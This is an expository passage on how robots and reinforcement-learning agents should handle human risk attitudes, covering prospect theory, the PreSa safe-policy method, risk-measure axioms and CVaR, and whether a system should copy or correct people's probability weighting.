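Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, borrow from prospect theory in another way. Their method, *PreSa*, learns from comparisons of short segments and from labels that mark each segment as safe or unsafe. It trains a policy directly, without learning a reward. Each segment gets a score u, which is high if the new policy is more likely than a reference policy to take the actions in the segment. The program subtracts the average score, which serves as the reference point, and minimises

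$$\lambda_s\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{safe}}\bigl[1 - S(u)\bigr] + \lambda_u\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{unsafe}}\bigl[1 - S(-u)\bigr]$$

where S is the logistic function. This makes the policy more likely to repeat safe segments and less likely to repeat unsafe ones. A larger λ_u makes unsafe segments count for more, in imitation of loss aversion.

In tests with simulated and human feedback, PreSa learned safe policies with high rewards and did better than existing methods, including some with access to the true rewards and costs. But its loss has no term for how a person weighs probabilities. Gong and colleagues adapted the loss from a method for language models, and *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes that method as using CPT without probability distortion.

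A cautious delivery customer and a bold one would both label a collision as unsafe, so PreSa would learn the same thing from each. The designer sets the attitude to risk in PreSa's training objective, so PreSa is closest to the methods with a cautious planner. The reference point and the extra weight on losses determine how strongly each label affects training, and are not estimates of anyone's attitude to gambles.

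### Should a robot copy people's probability weighting?

A program that models distorted probabilities when it interprets answers doesn't have to use them when it plans. If the robot copies the CPT customer completely, it will cross the square only when the risk is below about 0.2%. If it keeps the customer's value function but uses the true probabilities, it will accept up to 1.5%, and if it simply averages the reward, 2.7%. (These figures are rough, because Tversky and Kahneman's weighting function is unreliable for such small probabilities.)

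On the market day, all three of these robots would cross the square, and only the robot that had mistaken the customer's caution for part of the reward would take the detour. A designer therefore has reason to estimate the reward separately from the customer's attitude to risk, whether the robot will copy that attitude or correct it.

The argument for copying people's attitude to risk is that a system built to serve people should produce the outcomes they prefer. Prashanth L.A., Jie and colleagues (2015) make this argument in *Cumulative Prospect Theory Meets Reinforcement Learning*, and also argue that expected utility does not describe those preferences, whatever the shape of the utility function. Their example is a set of traffic signals that should satisfy travellers. In *Reinforcement Learning Beyond Expectation*, Ramasubramanian, Niu and colleagues (2021) optimise a cost based on cumulative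 prospect theory so that an agent will closely mimic its human users.

Clatterbuck's team give the strongest version of this argument. Suppose a financial adviser secretly bets a cautious client's savings, and the bet pays off. A client who cares only about money has lost nothing, but one who also cares about not having their savings put at risk has lost something despite being richer. A robot that overrides such a person's caution is paternalistic. The argument is especially strong for robots that act as a person's representative, because other people will take the robot's choices as the person's own.

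Prashanth L.A. and colleagues add that copying protects against errors in the robot's model. They compare a guaranteed $11 with a 0.1% chance of $10,000, which is worth $10 on average. If the true chance is 0.2%, an investor who maximises the average payoff should switch to the gamble, so a tiny error reverses the decision. They argue that CPT allows for such errors by inflating small probabilities. This argument is less convincing, because inflating them only moves the point at which a small error reverses the decision. With the 1992 medians, a CPT investor switches at a chance of about 1 in 18,000 instead of 1 in 909. Inflating small probabilities also makes a robot pursue unlikely prizes.

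Copying also requires estimating the whole distribution of outcomes, which takes many runs because the 1992 weighting function is infinitely steep at zero. For gains, the researchers' upper bound on the number of runs needed rises almost tenfold each time the designer halves the permitted error, compared with fourfold for a less steep function.

The case for correcting is that some of what CPT describes looks like error. Clatterbuck and colleagues note that it is hard to tell whether someone who overweights a small probability dislikes the risk or has misjudged it. Someone who reacts to a 2% chance as if it were 6% may not want a robot to repeat the mistake. Caution in each decision can also work against a person's long-term aims. Clatterbuck's team reproduce an investment company's illustration in which $10,000 invested from 1970 to 2014 grows to $389,519 in a cautious portfolio and $892,028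 in an aggressive one, although the aggressive portfolio's largest loss was 44%, compared with 14% for the cautious one.

Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, propose standards that do not depend on how people behave. They reject plain averaging, since a passenger would hardly be reassured to hear that a car does not crash on average. They also reject planning for the worst case, because a car that must never crash would never leave the garage. They imagine an agency that makes each robot's owner pay a deposit to cover the robot's uncertain costs, and argue that any sensible rule for setting the deposit should satisfy six axioms:

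- **Monotonicity.** If one robot costs at least as much as another in every outcome, its deposit is at least as large.
- **Translation invariance.** A fixed extra charge raises the deposit by exactly that amount.
- **Positive homogeneity.** Doubling every cost doubles the deposit.
- **Subadditivity.** Two robots together need no more than the sum of their separate deposits.
- **Comonotone additivity.** If two robots' costs always rise and fall together, their deposits simply add up.
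- **Law invariance.** Two tasks with the same distribution of costs need the same deposit.

Under CPT, adding the same amount to every outcome can change which option is preferred, which violates translation invariance. Prashanth's team give the example of people who take a guaranteed $500 over a 50% chance of $1,000, but prefer a 50% chance of losing $1,000 to a guaranteed loss of $500. Subtracting $1,000 from every outcome of the first choice gives the second. If a robot copied this pattern, adding the same fixed charge to every route could change which route it took.

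CVaR satisfies all six axioms, as do plain averaging and worst-case planning despite their faults. Rules that satisfy the axioms may give extra weight to bad outcomes but never to good ones. Correcting a customer's probability weighting therefore doesn't require plain averaging. The axioms don't determine how cautious the robot should be, so someone still has to choose a value such as α.

The axioms are also open to dispute. Translation invariance excludes the customer with the square-root utility, whose choices depend on what the robot has already earned, though that customer doesn't seem irrational. Majumdar and Pavone defend positive homogeneity by comparing it to a change of currency, but multiplying the real costs by 100 also raises the stakes. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite a study of farmers in India who became more cautious as the stakes rose.

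The answer may depend on whether the customer would still endorse the distortion once they understood it. A designer could explain that a 2% risk means about 20 collisions in 1,000 trips, and ask again. If the customer still prefers the empty street, their caution is hard to dismiss as a misjudgement, and the robot should respect it. If they change their mind, the robot has no reason to copy their original choice.

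The pedestrians in the square also have an interest in how much risk the robot takes, but nobody has asked them. Clatterbuck's team describe one option, *deference with guardrails*, in which the system follows its user's attitude to risk unless that attitude is unreasonable. Under CPT, such limits are necessary because people underweight likely outcomes. With the 1992 medians, a 90% chance of a collision gets a weight of only 77%. A robot could copy the customer's extra caution about unlikely accidents but not their boldness about likely ones.
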